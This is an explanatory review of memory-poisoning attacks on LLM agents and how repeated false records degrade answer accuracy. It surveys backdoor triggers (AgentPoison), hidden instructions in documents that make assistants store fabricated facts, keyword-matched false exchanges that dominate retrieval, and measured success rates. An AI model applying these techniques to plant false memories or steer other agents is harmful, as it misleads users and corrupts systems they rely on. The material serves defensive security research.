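# Memory poisoning of LLM agents by repeated false information, and its effect on answer accuracy

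## How an agent's memory works and how false records enter it

Memory poisoning means making an AI agent's later answers or actions wrong by putting content into its memory. An agent here is a large language model (LLM) inside software that lets it do more than reply once. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a system that plans, calls tools, acts in an outside environment and adjusts to the results.

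The model keeps nothing from one session (a separate conversation or task) to the next. Its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same, and its prompt, the text it reads before it answers, starts afresh. The agent carries information between sessions only through a memory store. This is a collection of records outside the weights, such as facts about the user, past answers and summaries, which the agent can read in later sessions.

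A memory store saves users from explaining the same thing twice, but a false record in it can be retrieved in every later session on the same subject. If false records keep entering the store, answers may get worse even when the questions contain no false information. Most of the evidence on the size of this effect dates from 2025 and 2026.

### Write, store, retrieve, answer

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, reduces the memory cycle to two operations. Before session $t$, the agent retrieves context $c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the user's request and $M_{t-1}$ is the memory store after the previous session. The agent then works on the request with $c_t$ in its prompt. When the session ends, a write operation updates the store to $M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$, where $\tau_t$ is the session's trace. The trace includes everything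 the agent read during the session, so a sentence from a web page can be stored just as a sentence from the user can.

Retrieval is usually a similarity search. In the version that Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) describe in *AgentPoison*, an encoder turns the question and each stored record's key into vectors, and the agent takes the $k$ records whose vectors are closest in direction to the question's. This search ranks records by topic without checking whether they are true, so a false statement about the right subject can rank highly. Some assistants work differently. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) also tested a design in which a second model picks the relevant memories and another, which they attribute to ChatGPT, that places every memory in the prompt.

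Agents write to memory in more varied ways than they retrieve from it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four write channels. The agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something, or follow a standing policy in its system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) to save whatever seems relevant. It may also summarize a long history when the prompt fills up or the session closes, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. An explicit instruction fixes the content of the record, but in the other three channels the model judges what is worth keeping.

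For example, a purchasing assistant has 200 records in its memory. Only one covers the payment terms of a supplier, Harlow Paper, and it correctly lists invoices as due after 30 days. The assistant retrieves five records for each question. A round is one cycle in which content may enter memory and the assistant may then use that memory to answer questions. In each round, one false record giving the terms as 60 days enters memory, and then someone asks when Harlow's invoice is due.

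| Retrieved record | After round one | After round four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harlow: 30 days (true) | Harlow: 30 days (true) |
| 2 | Harlow: 60 days (false) | Harlow: 60 days (false, from round one) |
| 3 | Harlow's delivery address | Harlow: 60 days (false, from round two) |
| 4 | Another supplier's payment terms | Harlow: 60 days (false, from round three) |
| 5 | Who approves large invoices | Harlow: 60 days (false, from round four) |

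After round one, the model reads one false record and one true one. After round four, it reads four false records and one true one, although false records still make up only about 2% of the store (4 of 204). In round five, there are six records about Harlow's terms but only five places in the prompt, so the true one may be left out. If it is, the model can't recover it from memory, however carefully it reasons. While the true record is still in the prompt, the model might side with the majority, prefer the newest record or point out the conflict.

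The example assumes that every false record is stored and outranks the unrelated ones, but real systems may not store them all. Yang and colleagues planted one piece of text per run in five memory systems. Four of them kept some form of it in at least 97% of runs, while Mem0, which uses a model to extract facts from each session, kept it in 61%. A store can also end up with more poisoned records than anyone injected, because the agent can retrieve a poisoned record, act on it, and write the outcome back as a new record. Yang and colleagues call this propagation. In A-MEM, a system of linked notes, about 40% of the later sessions that retrieved any poisoned content retrieved at least one record created this way.

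### Prompt injection, training data and honest mistakes

Prompt injection means planting text in a model's input to make the model do what an attacker wants. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, quotes David Kasabji of the firm Conscia, who says that the effect of prompt injection on its own "typically disappears" when the session ends, whereas a planted memory may come back weeks later in a conversation the attacker has no part in.

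*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory poisoning from indirect prompt injection. An indirect prompt injection occurs when an agent follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source, such as a web page, and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. Memory poisoning happens in two steps. For example, at $t_1$ an untrusted document leads the agent to store a record that a user, Alice, has temporary administrator rights. At $t_2$ Alice makes a request, and the agent retrieves the record and grants her access she is not entitled to. Nobody injects anything at $t_2$, so a filter on that session's new inputs would not detect the attack.

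Memory poisoning and prompt injection often occur together, since prompt injection is a common way to get a false record written, so catalogues of attacks sometimes group them. MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems has an entry called *AI Agent Context Poisoning* that covers both adding to memory and manipulating a single thread of messages.

Training-data poisoning corrupts the examples a model learns from, so the damage ends up in its weights. Memory poisoning leaves the weights unchanged and, as Chen and colleagues stress, needs no training. Its harm is far easier to isolate in experiments than harm inside a network's weights, because researchers can list, date and delete records, or restore an earlier copy of the store and ask the same questions again.

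An agent can also save false records without an attacker. For example, it may misread an invoice, conclude that Harlow allows 60 days, and save that conclusion. The record may match a planted one word for word, and Dash and colleagues observe that current systems have no robust way of tracking where a record came from. Poisoning and honest error have different causes, but the later answer may be equally wrong. Even accurate memories can do harm when an agent applies them in the wrong setting. Pulipaka and colleagues cite earlier work in which models brought memories into unrelated conversations or became more likely to flatter the user because of them.

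### False statements, irrelevant text and hidden instructions

Injected content also does damage in different ways. False statements, such as the 60-day records, compete with true ones. Irrelevant text makes no claim about the question, but if it resembles the question closely enough, it takes up places among the $k$ retrieved records and may distract the model. A hidden instruction directs the agent to do something. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an email misstates a user's preference about forwarding invoices. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while an agent that stores the preference might leak every later one.

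The natural test for hidden instructions is whether the agent obeys them. From here on, the subject is false statements and irrelevant text, where the natural test is whether the agent still answers correctly.

False statements are also harder to filter. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors on content with explicit instructions or trigger phrases, and on content that reads like ordinary facts or records of past work. PromptArmor, the strongest detector before any retraining, caught 84% of the explicit content and 42.5% of the ordinary-looking content. How often an agent stores a bare falsehood depends heavily on the agent. Fabricated facts with no instruction attached entered the memory of OpenClaw, which has a cautious write policy, in 8% of cases, and the memory of HERMES, which saves more freely, in 64.5%. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap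 comes from the software around it.

Repetition helps a false claim get into memory. Dash and colleagues spread the same claim across an agent's inputs, both verbatim and in paraphrase, and let the agent summarise its history. The summariser treated repetition as a sign of importance, and the claim reached memory in 45% of cases on OpenClaw and 85% on HERMES. Repetition can therefore help a falsehood both when the agent decides what to keep and when several copies appear together in one prompt.

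### The routes in

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, trace memory writes to explicit user instructions, summaries of dialogue, observations of the environment and memories shared by other agents. User messages are the most obvious route for false records. A user may be wrong, and where several people share a memory store, an attacker can plant records just by asking ordinary-looking questions. Text from documents and web pages enters when someone asks the agent to summarize them. In MemoryDojo, the poisoned text appears once, at the end of a single tool result, and every later task is genuine. There is less evidence on messages between agents. Shahriar and colleagues surveyed 274 papers and found this route largely understudied in attack benchmarks.

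The best evidence that real assistants store planted memories comes from Pulipaka and colleagues' study of what they call sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker controls only a document that the user gives to the assistant. The document contains a hidden instruction meant to make the assistant store a fabricated fact about the user, which lies dormant until a relevant conversation comes up. The assistant stores the false statement rather than the instruction. The researchers built 700 pairs of documents and target memories and tested them on six models in reconstructions of the assistants' own set-ups.

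When the attack text was refined automatically and the model managed its own memory tool, GPT-5.5 stored target memories about preferences, beliefs or conversational behaviour in 99.8% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 64%. For memories meant to steer an agent's actions, the rates were 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A cruder attack, a fake user review at the end of the document, worked less than 5% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 79% of the time on DeepSeek V4-Pro. GPT-5.5 was also markedly harder to poison when the software around it was modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

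They then tested a sample by hand on the live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi, a Chinese assistant, in 22 of 25. The sample included only attacks that had already succeeded in the reconstructions, so these results show that success there usually carries over to the real product. They do not show that 96% of attempts on Claude succeed, and the 6.5% above suggests that the overall rate is much lower.

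Pulipaka and colleagues found that when a second model selected which stored memories to retrieve, planted behavioural memories surfaced for 90 to 95% of related questions and 3 to 8% of unrelated ones. This selectivity does not protect against a false fact, because the related questions are the ones whose answers it can corrupt.

### From AgentPoison to the OWASP list

AgentPoison, from July 2024, was the first backdoor attack on an agent's long-term memory or knowledge base. Earlier backdoor attacks on agents had poisoned the training data. Chen and colleagues instead added a few malicious examples to the store and optimised a short trigger phrase so that the encoder would place any question containing it near those examples in vector space, and the agent would retrieve them. They tested the attack on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent. With less than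 0.1% of the store poisoned, triggered questions retrieved a malicious example 82% of the time, and the full attack, through to the harmful outcome, succeeded 63% of the time. The abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, but the end-to-end rate is 63%.

AgentPoison differs in two ways from the accumulating damage described at the start. The attacker needs some access to the memory store, for example through a third-party retrieval service or an openly editable source. The attack is also designed to leave answers to ordinary questions unaffected. Performance without the trigger fell by less than 1%, so an accuracy test on clean questions would have shown almost no change.

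Later attacks required less access. The attackers in Dash and colleagues' study cannot read or edit the memory store and can only plant content where an agent will come across it. Real incidents had also occurred by then, and Dash and colleagues list cases involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock.

In December 2025 OWASP (2025), an open community that publishes lists of software security risks, released a Top 10 for agentic applications with input from more than 100 specialists. The sixth entry, ASI06, is "Memory & Context Poisoning". Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* includes attempts to "plant false knowledge" in its definition of the entry. Of the patterns in PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, a vendor's summary, the closest to one false record per round is long-term drift, in which repeated small contaminations gradually change what an agent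 has stored.

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a case from Cisco's research. A developer using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, copied a repository and approved the agent's suggestion to install missing packages. The installation let malicious content into the agent's persistent memory and global configuration, where it kept shaping the agent's behaviour across projects and even after a reboot. Anthropic has since closed this route by removing user memories from the system prompt.

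### What to measure

A false record has to pass several stages before it changes an answer, and each stage has its own measure.

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Dose | How much false or irrelevant content has gone in, as a number of records or a share of the store |
| Accumulated exposure | The total dose over all rounds so far, less whatever has faded or the agent has deleted or overwritten |
| Injection success rate | Share of attempted injections that end up in the store |
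| Retrieval rate | Share of later questions for which the agent retrieves a poisoned record |
| Attack success rate | Share of test cases in which the agent gives the answer or takes the action that the injected content aims at |
| Answer accuracy | Share of test questions that the agent answers correctly |
| Answer-change rate | Share of questions whose answer differs between clean and poisoned memory, whether or not it was right before |

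In the Harlow example, the dose is one record per round, so the accumulated exposure after round four is four records.

Planted text can enter an agent's memory without affecting what the agent later does. Yang and colleagues found some form of the planted text in the store in 98% of runs with Graphiti, a memory system that represents facts as a graph. The agent retrieved it in 33% of later sessions and did what the attacker wanted in 8%. In one run they inspected, the store held the exact text, but the search returned short facts about relations between things, and the planted text was not among them.

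The term "attack success rate" also has no settled meaning. Dash and colleagues use it for the share of attacks that reach the memory store, which is listed as injection success in the table above. Yang and colleagues use it for how often the agent obeys the poisoned text in the session where that text first appears, before memory plays any part. These percentages are not directly comparable because they measure different stages of the process.

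Attack success also doesn't measure how poisoning affects questions the attacker did not target. Measuring that requires comparing answer accuracy with a clean control, an otherwise identical run in which nobody injected anything false. Yang and colleagues asked a held-out question about each agent's harmless earlier conversations, which the planted text did not target. They found that poisoning lowered accuracy in three of the five memory systems, A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0.

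Loss of accuracy and answer-change rate can differ widely, for example when an agent answers the same ten multiple-choice questions once with clean memory and once with poisoned memory.

| Question | Correct answer | Clean control | Poisoned memory | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | Right both times |
| 2 | C | C | B | Right to wrong |
| 3 | B | B | B | Right both times |
| 4 | D | D | A | Right to wrong |
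| 5 | A | C | A | Wrong to right |
| 6 | C | C | C | Right both times |
| 7 | B | D | A | Wrong to a different wrong answer |
| 8 | D | D | D | Right both times |
| 9 | A | A | C | Right to wrong |
| 10 | C | B | B | Same wrong answer |

Accuracy falls from 7 in 10 to 5 in 10, a loss of 20 percentage points. But five answers changed, so the answer-change rate is 50%. If $a$ answers go from right to wrong, $b$ from wrong to right and $c$ from one wrong answer to another, then over $N$ questions

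$$\text{loss of accuracy} = \frac{a-b}{N}, \qquad \text{answer-change rate} = \frac{a+b+c}{N}.$$

Here $a=3$, $b=1$ and $c=1$. Lucky corrections offset some of the lost accuracy, and changes from one wrong answer to another don't affect accuracy at all. The answer-change rate is therefore always at least as large as the loss of accuracy, so a study that reports only the change rate will make the same poisoning look worse than one that reports only the accuracy loss.

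Many models choose their words partly at random, so two runs with identical clean memory can disagree on a few questions. If two clean runs differ on one question in ten, some of the 50% is probably noise. Running the clean control more than once would show how often clean runs differ.

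## False facts and repeated answer patterns in a multiple-choice agent

Multiple-choice questions suit experiments on memory poisoning because each answer is a single letter, so researchers can compare a clean run with a poisoned one question by question. Sakib and Das (2026), in *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*, made two such comparisons. In the first, they put false facts into an agent's memory before asking it clean questions. In the second, they gave the agent earlier questions that needed no false statements but whose correct answer was always option C, and checked whether it then chose C more often.

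### The agent and its scores with clean memory

For each question, a planning module decides whether to look up background knowledge, retrieve stored examples, call an external tool or answer straight away. The model then picks an option, using the question and whatever the planner gathered. Afterwards the agent saves details such as the question, its answer and the planner's decision. In the clean condition, the memory holds only neutral material.

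Sakib and Das kept this software fixed and changed the model inside it. They used two of OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4o mini, and two open models, Google's Gemma2-9B and Microsoft's Phi3-14B. GPT-5.4 mini came out in 2026 and the other three in 2024. The four-option questions covered machine learning, cybersecurity and networking. They came from Open Quiz Commons (a public bank of quiz questions), MMLU (a widely used academic benchmark) and PrepBharat (an exam-preparation site).

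Averaged over six question sets, accuracy with clean memory was 93.48% for GPT-5.4 mini, 90.23% for GPT-4o mini, 81.34% for Gemma2-9B and 72.86% for Phi3-14B. Open Quiz Commons was the easiest source. On machine learning questions, GPT-4o mini scored 98.18% on Open Quiz Commons and 70.31% on MMLU.

The memory tests seem to have used only Open Quiz Commons, the easy source. Sakib and Das name it for the option-C test. They don't name a source for the false-fact test, but its 1,064 answers come to 266 per model, the combined size of the three Open Quiz Commons sets. The models therefore already knew most of the answers, and a harder exam might have made them rely more on memory.

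### False facts in memory

In the paper's example, the agent has a record from an earlier conversation that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and is later asked for the capital in a question that contains nothing false. Sakib and Das call the answer-change rate an attack success rate here.

The paper reports 82 changed answers out of 1,064, or 7.80%, but 82 is 7.71% of 1,064. Converting the paper's percentages for each model and subject back into whole questions gives 83 changes, which is 7.80%, so the correct count is probably 83.

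| Model | Right with clean memory (of 266) | Changed: machine learning (of 110) | Changed: cybersecurity (of 58) | Changed: networking (of 98) | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 263 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (0.4%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 261 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 (1.9%) |
| Gemma2-9B | 245 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 (7.5%) |
| Phi3-14B | 221 | 19 | 20 | 18 | 57 (21.4%) |

Phi3-14B accounted for more than two thirds of the changed answers. Its highest rate of changed answers, 34.48%, was in cybersecurity, where its accuracy with clean memory was also lowest, at 60.34%. A model may rely more on memory for questions it can't otherwise answer, but this can't fully explain the changes, because Phi3-14B also changed 17.27% of its machine-learning answers despite getting 94.55% of those questions right with clean memory.

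GPT-5.4 mini changed one answer in 266. It may have rejected the false records, or they may never have reached its prompt because the planner chose to answer directly or retrieved something else. Sakib and Das don't report a retrieval rate, so their results can't show which explanation is correct.

The study doesn't report accuracy after the false facts were added, either, but the clean scores limit what it could have been. In machine learning, Phi3-14B had only 6 wrong answers before the false facts were added, so at least 13 of its 19 changes must have gone from right to wrong. Its accuracy there must have fallen from 94.5% to between 77% and 88%. The clean scores are least informative in cybersecurity, where Phi3-14B changed 34.48% of its answers, the most striking number in the study. It started with 35 right and 23 wrong, so those 20 changes could have left it with anywhere from 15 to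 55 right.

Some of the changes may also be noise, since the paper reports no second clean run. It doesn't give the number of false records either, so the results can't show how the damage grows as that number increases.

### Earlier questions whose answer was always C

For the second test, the agent first went through five example questions whose correct answer was C. Sakib and Das measured the effect with what they call steering gain:

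$$SG_C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbb{I}[\hat{y}_i^{C} = C] - \mathbb{I}[\hat{y}_i = C]\right)$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the agent's answer to question $i$ with its original memory, $\hat{y}_i^{C}$ is its answer after the examples, and $\mathbb{I}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the share of questions answered C afterwards minus the share answered C before. This is a difference in percentage points, although Sakib and Das describe it as a relative increase. Phi3-14B's share of C answers in cybersecurity rose from 13.79% to 22.41%, a steering gain of 8.62 points, or five more questions out of 58.

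They also tried corrective feedback. After the agent's first answer, the attacker either confirmed C or urged the agent to reconsider in favour of C, and the agent then answered again, at most once. Adding up the three subjects gives these totals:

| Model | Chose C with clean memory (of 266) | After five examples | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37 | 40 | 44 |
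| Gemma2-9B | 35 | 38 | 56 |
| Phi3-14B | 31 | 42 | 53 |

The examples had little effect. Across all four models, they added 19 choices of C in 1,064 answers, 11 of them from Phi3-14B, while feedback added 53. Gemma2-9B's answers barely changed with the examples, but it chose C more often after feedback, most of all in networking, where its rate of choosing C rose from 12.24% to 23.47%. However, the feedback is in the prompt for the current question, so this part of the experiment measures how a model responds to pressure within a session. It doesn't show that a stored record would have the same effect later.

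An agent can choose C more often without becoming less accurate. GPT-5.4 mini got 263 of the 266 questions right while choosing C 38 times, so C is the correct answer to between 35 and 41 questions. Phi3-14B chose C too rarely with clean memory, and many of its 11 extra C answers could be correct. After feedback, Gemma2-9B chose C 56 times, so at least 15 of those answers were wrong. Sakib and Das write that they also report the change in accuracy, but their results include only the rates of choosing C.

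The study always used five examples, so it can't show whether more repetition would steer the agent further. It also didn't include a run with five examples whose correct answers vary, so part of the small shift might come from having any extra examples in memory.

### Whether repetition makes a claim seem truer

A run of C answers gives the model a pattern to copy. Repeating a false statement might instead make it seem true to the model. Psychologists first demonstrated this "illusory truth effect" in people in 1977. People rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, even without evidence for it.

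*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) tested for the effect in 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants played by GPT-3. Each participant rated 32 statements for truth, interest, sentiment or importance, then rated a second set of 32, half of which they had already seen. GPT-3 keeps nothing between prompts, so the second prompt began with a recap of the first round's ratings, which served the same purpose as an agent's memory store.

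Having seen a middling statement before raised its truth rating on a six-point scale by 0.26 points in people and 0.54 in GPT-3. Ratings of interest, sentiment and importance didn't rise significantly in either group. The boost was larger for statements that had seemed less true. GPT-3 would add about 0.8 points to a statement it would otherwise rate 2, and under 0.3 to one it would rate 5, according to the fitted line. The effect disappeared when the first rating had also been about truth. For GPT-3, this may be because the recap then contained a truth rating it could repeat.

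GPT-3 is long out of date, and results differ among newer models. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four models play social media users. Each model read five feeds of four posts, with one post repeated in every feed, and then rated that post's claim and three new ones on a seven-point scale. All of this took place in one context window, so the model could still see the earlier posts when it gave its ratings. The title contrasts mere exposure, in which familiarity raises ratings of every kind, with the illusory truth effect, which is specific to ratings of truth.

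| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

The numbers are average differences between ratings of repeated and new statements. Bouleimen and colleagues see an illusory truth effect in Gemma, because its truth ratings rose more with repetition than its other ratings did. In Qwen, importance rose more than truth, which looks like a mere-exposure effect. Llama's gain in truth is tiny. GPT-5-nano, the only proprietary model of the four, rated repeated statements slightly less interesting than new ones.

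The experiment compares five appearances with none, so it can't show whether repetition added anything to the first appearance. That matters for an agent that takes in the same falsehood round after round. A rise of one point on a rating scale may also leave a multiple-choice answer unchanged. The surrounding posts affected ratings too, with differences between feeds accounting for about a quarter of all the variation.

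### Credibility or more copies in the prompt

Repetition may sway a model simply because the repeated answer appears more often in its context. A model predicts its answer from the text in front of it, so if three of the five retrieved records contain "60 days", it may choose that answer without treating the claim as better supported. If the extra copies alone cause the errors, merging duplicate records should prevent most of those errors. If the model treats repetition as evidence, a merged record that lists several confirmations could still mislead it.

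The cleanest attempt to separate the two is by Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*. They showed 13 open models conflicting tables about fictional people, buildings and events, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge. When each source had one table, the models generally preferred a government source to a social media user. The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed.

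| Support for the social media claim | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, from two different users | 33.90 |
| One table that names both users | 6.17 |
| Two copies of the table, from the same user | 30.04 |

Showing the models the same user's table twice was enough to overturn their preference for the government, while naming a second user in one table had little effect. This is almost the opposite of how they ought to respond, since a second user adds some credibility and a repeated table from the same user adds none. In this setting, extra copies explain most of the effect.

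Telling the models to weigh their sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. Retraining worked better, and when Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to answer the same way with and without a repeated table, and also prompted it to consider credibility, the effect of repetition shrank by up to 79.2%. They note that deleting duplicates would have solved the problem in their experiment, but that real collections are harder to deduplicate. The models had to answer without reasoning step by step, and a model that reasons first might notice that two tables are identical.

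*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) summarises work by Kurfali and Östling (2025), who hid contradictory statements in a long text and found that models tended to rely on the repeated ones. Such statements are a small part of the text, so a claim's influence probably depends more on how many copies it has compared with the claims that contradict it than on its share of the words.

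*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) compared the effects of repetition and explanation. It gave six models passages that contradicted their prior beliefs. Each passage either came with an explanation of the contradiction or was repeated until it was about as long as the explained version. When the task was to answer from the passage, repetition made the models follow it at least as much as the explanation did. The remaining errors tended to favour whichever answer appeared more often. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models respond mainly to good reasons, but the study did not test a version padded to the same length with neutral text, so the effect of length alone is unknown.

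The same study is a reason not to read too much into GPT-5.4 mini's steadiness in the quiz. Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to ignore a passage and answer from its own knowledge. The model gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when an implausible passage disagreed, and 33.7% when a single plausible passage disagreed. The questions came from datasets in which more than one answer is defensible, so not all of these changes are factual errors. But they show that a capable model can abandon its answer without any repetition.

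In *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, Fastowski and Kasneci (2024) took trivia questions that a model had already answered correctly and put one false sentence before each. They varied how many times they repeated the sentence, up to ten.

| Text before the question | GPT-4o accuracy | Llama-2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7% | 82.9% |
| One unrelated sentence | 95.8% | 73.4% |
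| False sentence, once | 92.1% | 35.9% |
| Twice | 75.9% | 23.1% |
| Five times | 71.0% | 18.2% |
| Ten times | 68.7% | 15.8% |

Llama-2-13B lost most of its accuracy after the first copy of the false information. GPT-4o kept most of its accuracy after the first copy, lost 16 points after the second, and lost only about 7 more over the next eight. Bouleimen and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that GPT-4o is resilient to repeated false information, which is hard to reconcile with its accuracy falling from 98.7% to 68.7%. When the prompt asked for the "true and exact" answer, GPT-4o still got 81.0% right after ten copies.

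The models also became more confident in their wrong answers as the number of copies increased. Confidence here is the probability a model gives to the words of its answer. Fastowski and Kasneci suspect that the models become convinced, but this probability would also rise if a model were copying words it had just read ten times.

Repeating a statement doesn't always increase its effect on a model. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of translation, the prompt included a rule for translating a particular word. Models used the rule in 75.07% of cases when it appeared once, 75.48% when it appeared twice, 73.23% when it appeared three times and 71.65% when it appeared five times. Repetition may not have helped because a rule is an instruction rather than a claim about the world.

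On balance, extra copies explain more of the evidence than credibility does. The truth-specific effects in GPT-3 and Gemma are the main reason to think something like credibility also plays a part, but the GPT-5-nano results show that it doesn't in every model.

### Whether confirmed facts resist overwriting

Repetition can also matter before any question arrives, when a memory system decides whether to replace an old record with new information. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) presents MemProbe, a set of tests for such decisions. One group of tests, on "consolidation strength", varies how much support a fact has before challenging it. A fact that several interactions have confirmed should survive a weak or unreliable challenge, but strong and reliable evidence should still change it.

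Ding and Wu borrow this idea from research on human memory, where well-learned associations are harder to disrupt. They treat it as a standard for how agents should behave, and the study doesn't establish that current systems protect facts more when they have been confirmed more often. On the 56 consolidation questions, scores ran from 33.9% for Mem0 to 96.4% for A-MEM, with Graphiti at 75.0%. A model that read the whole conversation scored 91.1%. Ding and Wu don't break these results down by number of confirmations. Systems that did well on one of MemProbe's four kinds of test tended to do well on all of them, so a high consolidation score may mostly reflect a generally good memory system.

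A system that did follow the standard could protect a falsehood. If four records gave Harlow's payment terms as 60 days, a single correct invoice would look like the weak challenge. To avoid this, the system has to know where the confirmations came from, and Ding and Wu found that memory systems often lose this information. On questions about who had introduced a claim and whether anyone had accepted it, accuracy was 66.1% for a model reading the full conversation, 64.5% with A-MEM, and 17.7% with Mem0. In 20 of the 27 source errors they examined for Mem0, the retrieved records no longer contained the source. No model could tell from such records whether five people had confirmed the 60-day terms or the agent had read one false document five times.

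## Plain false statements as a small share of a large memory

The multiple-choice study does not establish how many false records the agent held or how often it retrieved them. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured both in a much larger memory. False statements made up 1.2% of that memory, and answer accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%.

### Three false exchanges per question

Karunanidhi tested Aegis, an open-source memory layer for agents from Karunanidhi's own company, Quantify Labs. The questions came from LongMemEval, a standard benchmark for chat assistants' long-term memory. Each is about something in a chat history of roughly 50 sessions, or 115,000 tokens (pieces of words).

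Aegis stored each exchange, meaning one user message and the assistant's reply, as a separate dated record. Each question had its own memory store of roughly 250 records, and the agent retrieved the 15 most similar to the question. Claude Sonnet 5 had to answer from those 15 alone, or abstain if they didn't contain the answer, and GPT-4o graded the result. With clean memory, the agent got 86.0% of the benchmark's 500 questions right. Karunanidhi drew 120 of the 500 for the poisoning runs, and accuracy on those with clean memory was 85.0%.

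Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the poison. For each question, it was given the true answer, made up a plausible wrong one and wrote three short exchanges asserting it. For example, one user has 20 Spotify playlists, but in a false exchange the user asks how many there are and the assistant answers 15. The exchanges contain no instructions or trigger phrases, and Haiku wrote them in one pass without testing them against the search.

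Karunanidhi calls this the weakest possible attack of its kind. The false statements were simple, but whoever wrote them knew each test question and its answer, and reused the question's key words. Scattering 360 false statements through the same memory at random would probably do much less damage.

| Run | Right answers (of 120) | Accuracy | False records among the 15 retrieved (average) | Questions with a false record ranked first |
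|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean control | 102 | 85.0% | 0 | 0% |
| Poisoned, no defence | 36 | 30.0% | 3.0 | 100% |
| Poisoned, small bonus for trusted sources | 38 | 31.7% | 3.0 | 87% |
| Poisoned, larger bonus for trusted sources | 57 | 47.5% | 1.3 | 2% |

With 120 questions, the sampling error on each accuracy is at most about nine points either way, so it can't explain a 55-point fall. Karunanidhi also expresses the result as "utility retained", the accuracy under attack divided by the clean accuracy, which is 35%.

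### How 1.2% of the store becomes a fifth of the prompt

As with the Harlow records, false records that make up a small share of the store can make up a large share of the prompt. A false exchange about Spotify playlists contains almost the same question as the test, so it scores very high in the similarity search. A genuine exchange may mention the number of playlists while the user is asking about something else, so it scores lower. The false records scored 0.32 higher in similarity than the genuine evidence, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

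All three false records reached the top 15 for every question, so they made up 20% of the retrieved text despite being only 1.2% of the store. One of them always ranked first. The other records hardly affect this, because most concern other subjects and rank too low to displace the false ones. With ten times as many records on other subjects, the false share of the store would drop to about 0.12%, but the prompt might look much the same. The store-size experiments in the next section test this prediction.

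There is independent support for the retrieval step. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, added documents to two public search collections, one of scientific abstracts (SciFact) and one on nutrition and health (NFCorpus). Each added document repeated a test question in full. The researchers first planted five documents for one question at a time, then five for every question at once, and counted how many of the top ten places the planted documents took. These are the results for a search that combines keywords with meaning:

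| Collection | Planted for one question: share of collection | Places taken (of 10) | Planted for every question: share of collection | Places taken (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.10% | 5.0 | 22.45% | 6.3 |
| NFCorpus | 0.14% | 4.2 | 30.77% | 6.2 |

The planted share of the store rose more than 200-fold, but the planted documents moved up only one or two places in the ranking. For any single question, the number of planted records written for that question therefore matters far more than the planted share of the whole store.

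An attacker doesn't need the exact question either. For 162 long SciFact questions, Sung and colleagues planted documents that contained only two random words from the question. At least one of these documents reached the top ten for 39.5% of the questions, rising to 89.5% with four words. They measured only retrieval, so their results don't show how many answers would have changed.

The false records did most of their damage while the true ones were still in the prompt. Karunanidhi also ran the same attack on a version of the memory that differed only in the source labels on some harmless records, and the search ignored those labels. The agent retrieved genuine evidence for 119 of the 120 questions (99.2%) but answered only 31.7% of them correctly.

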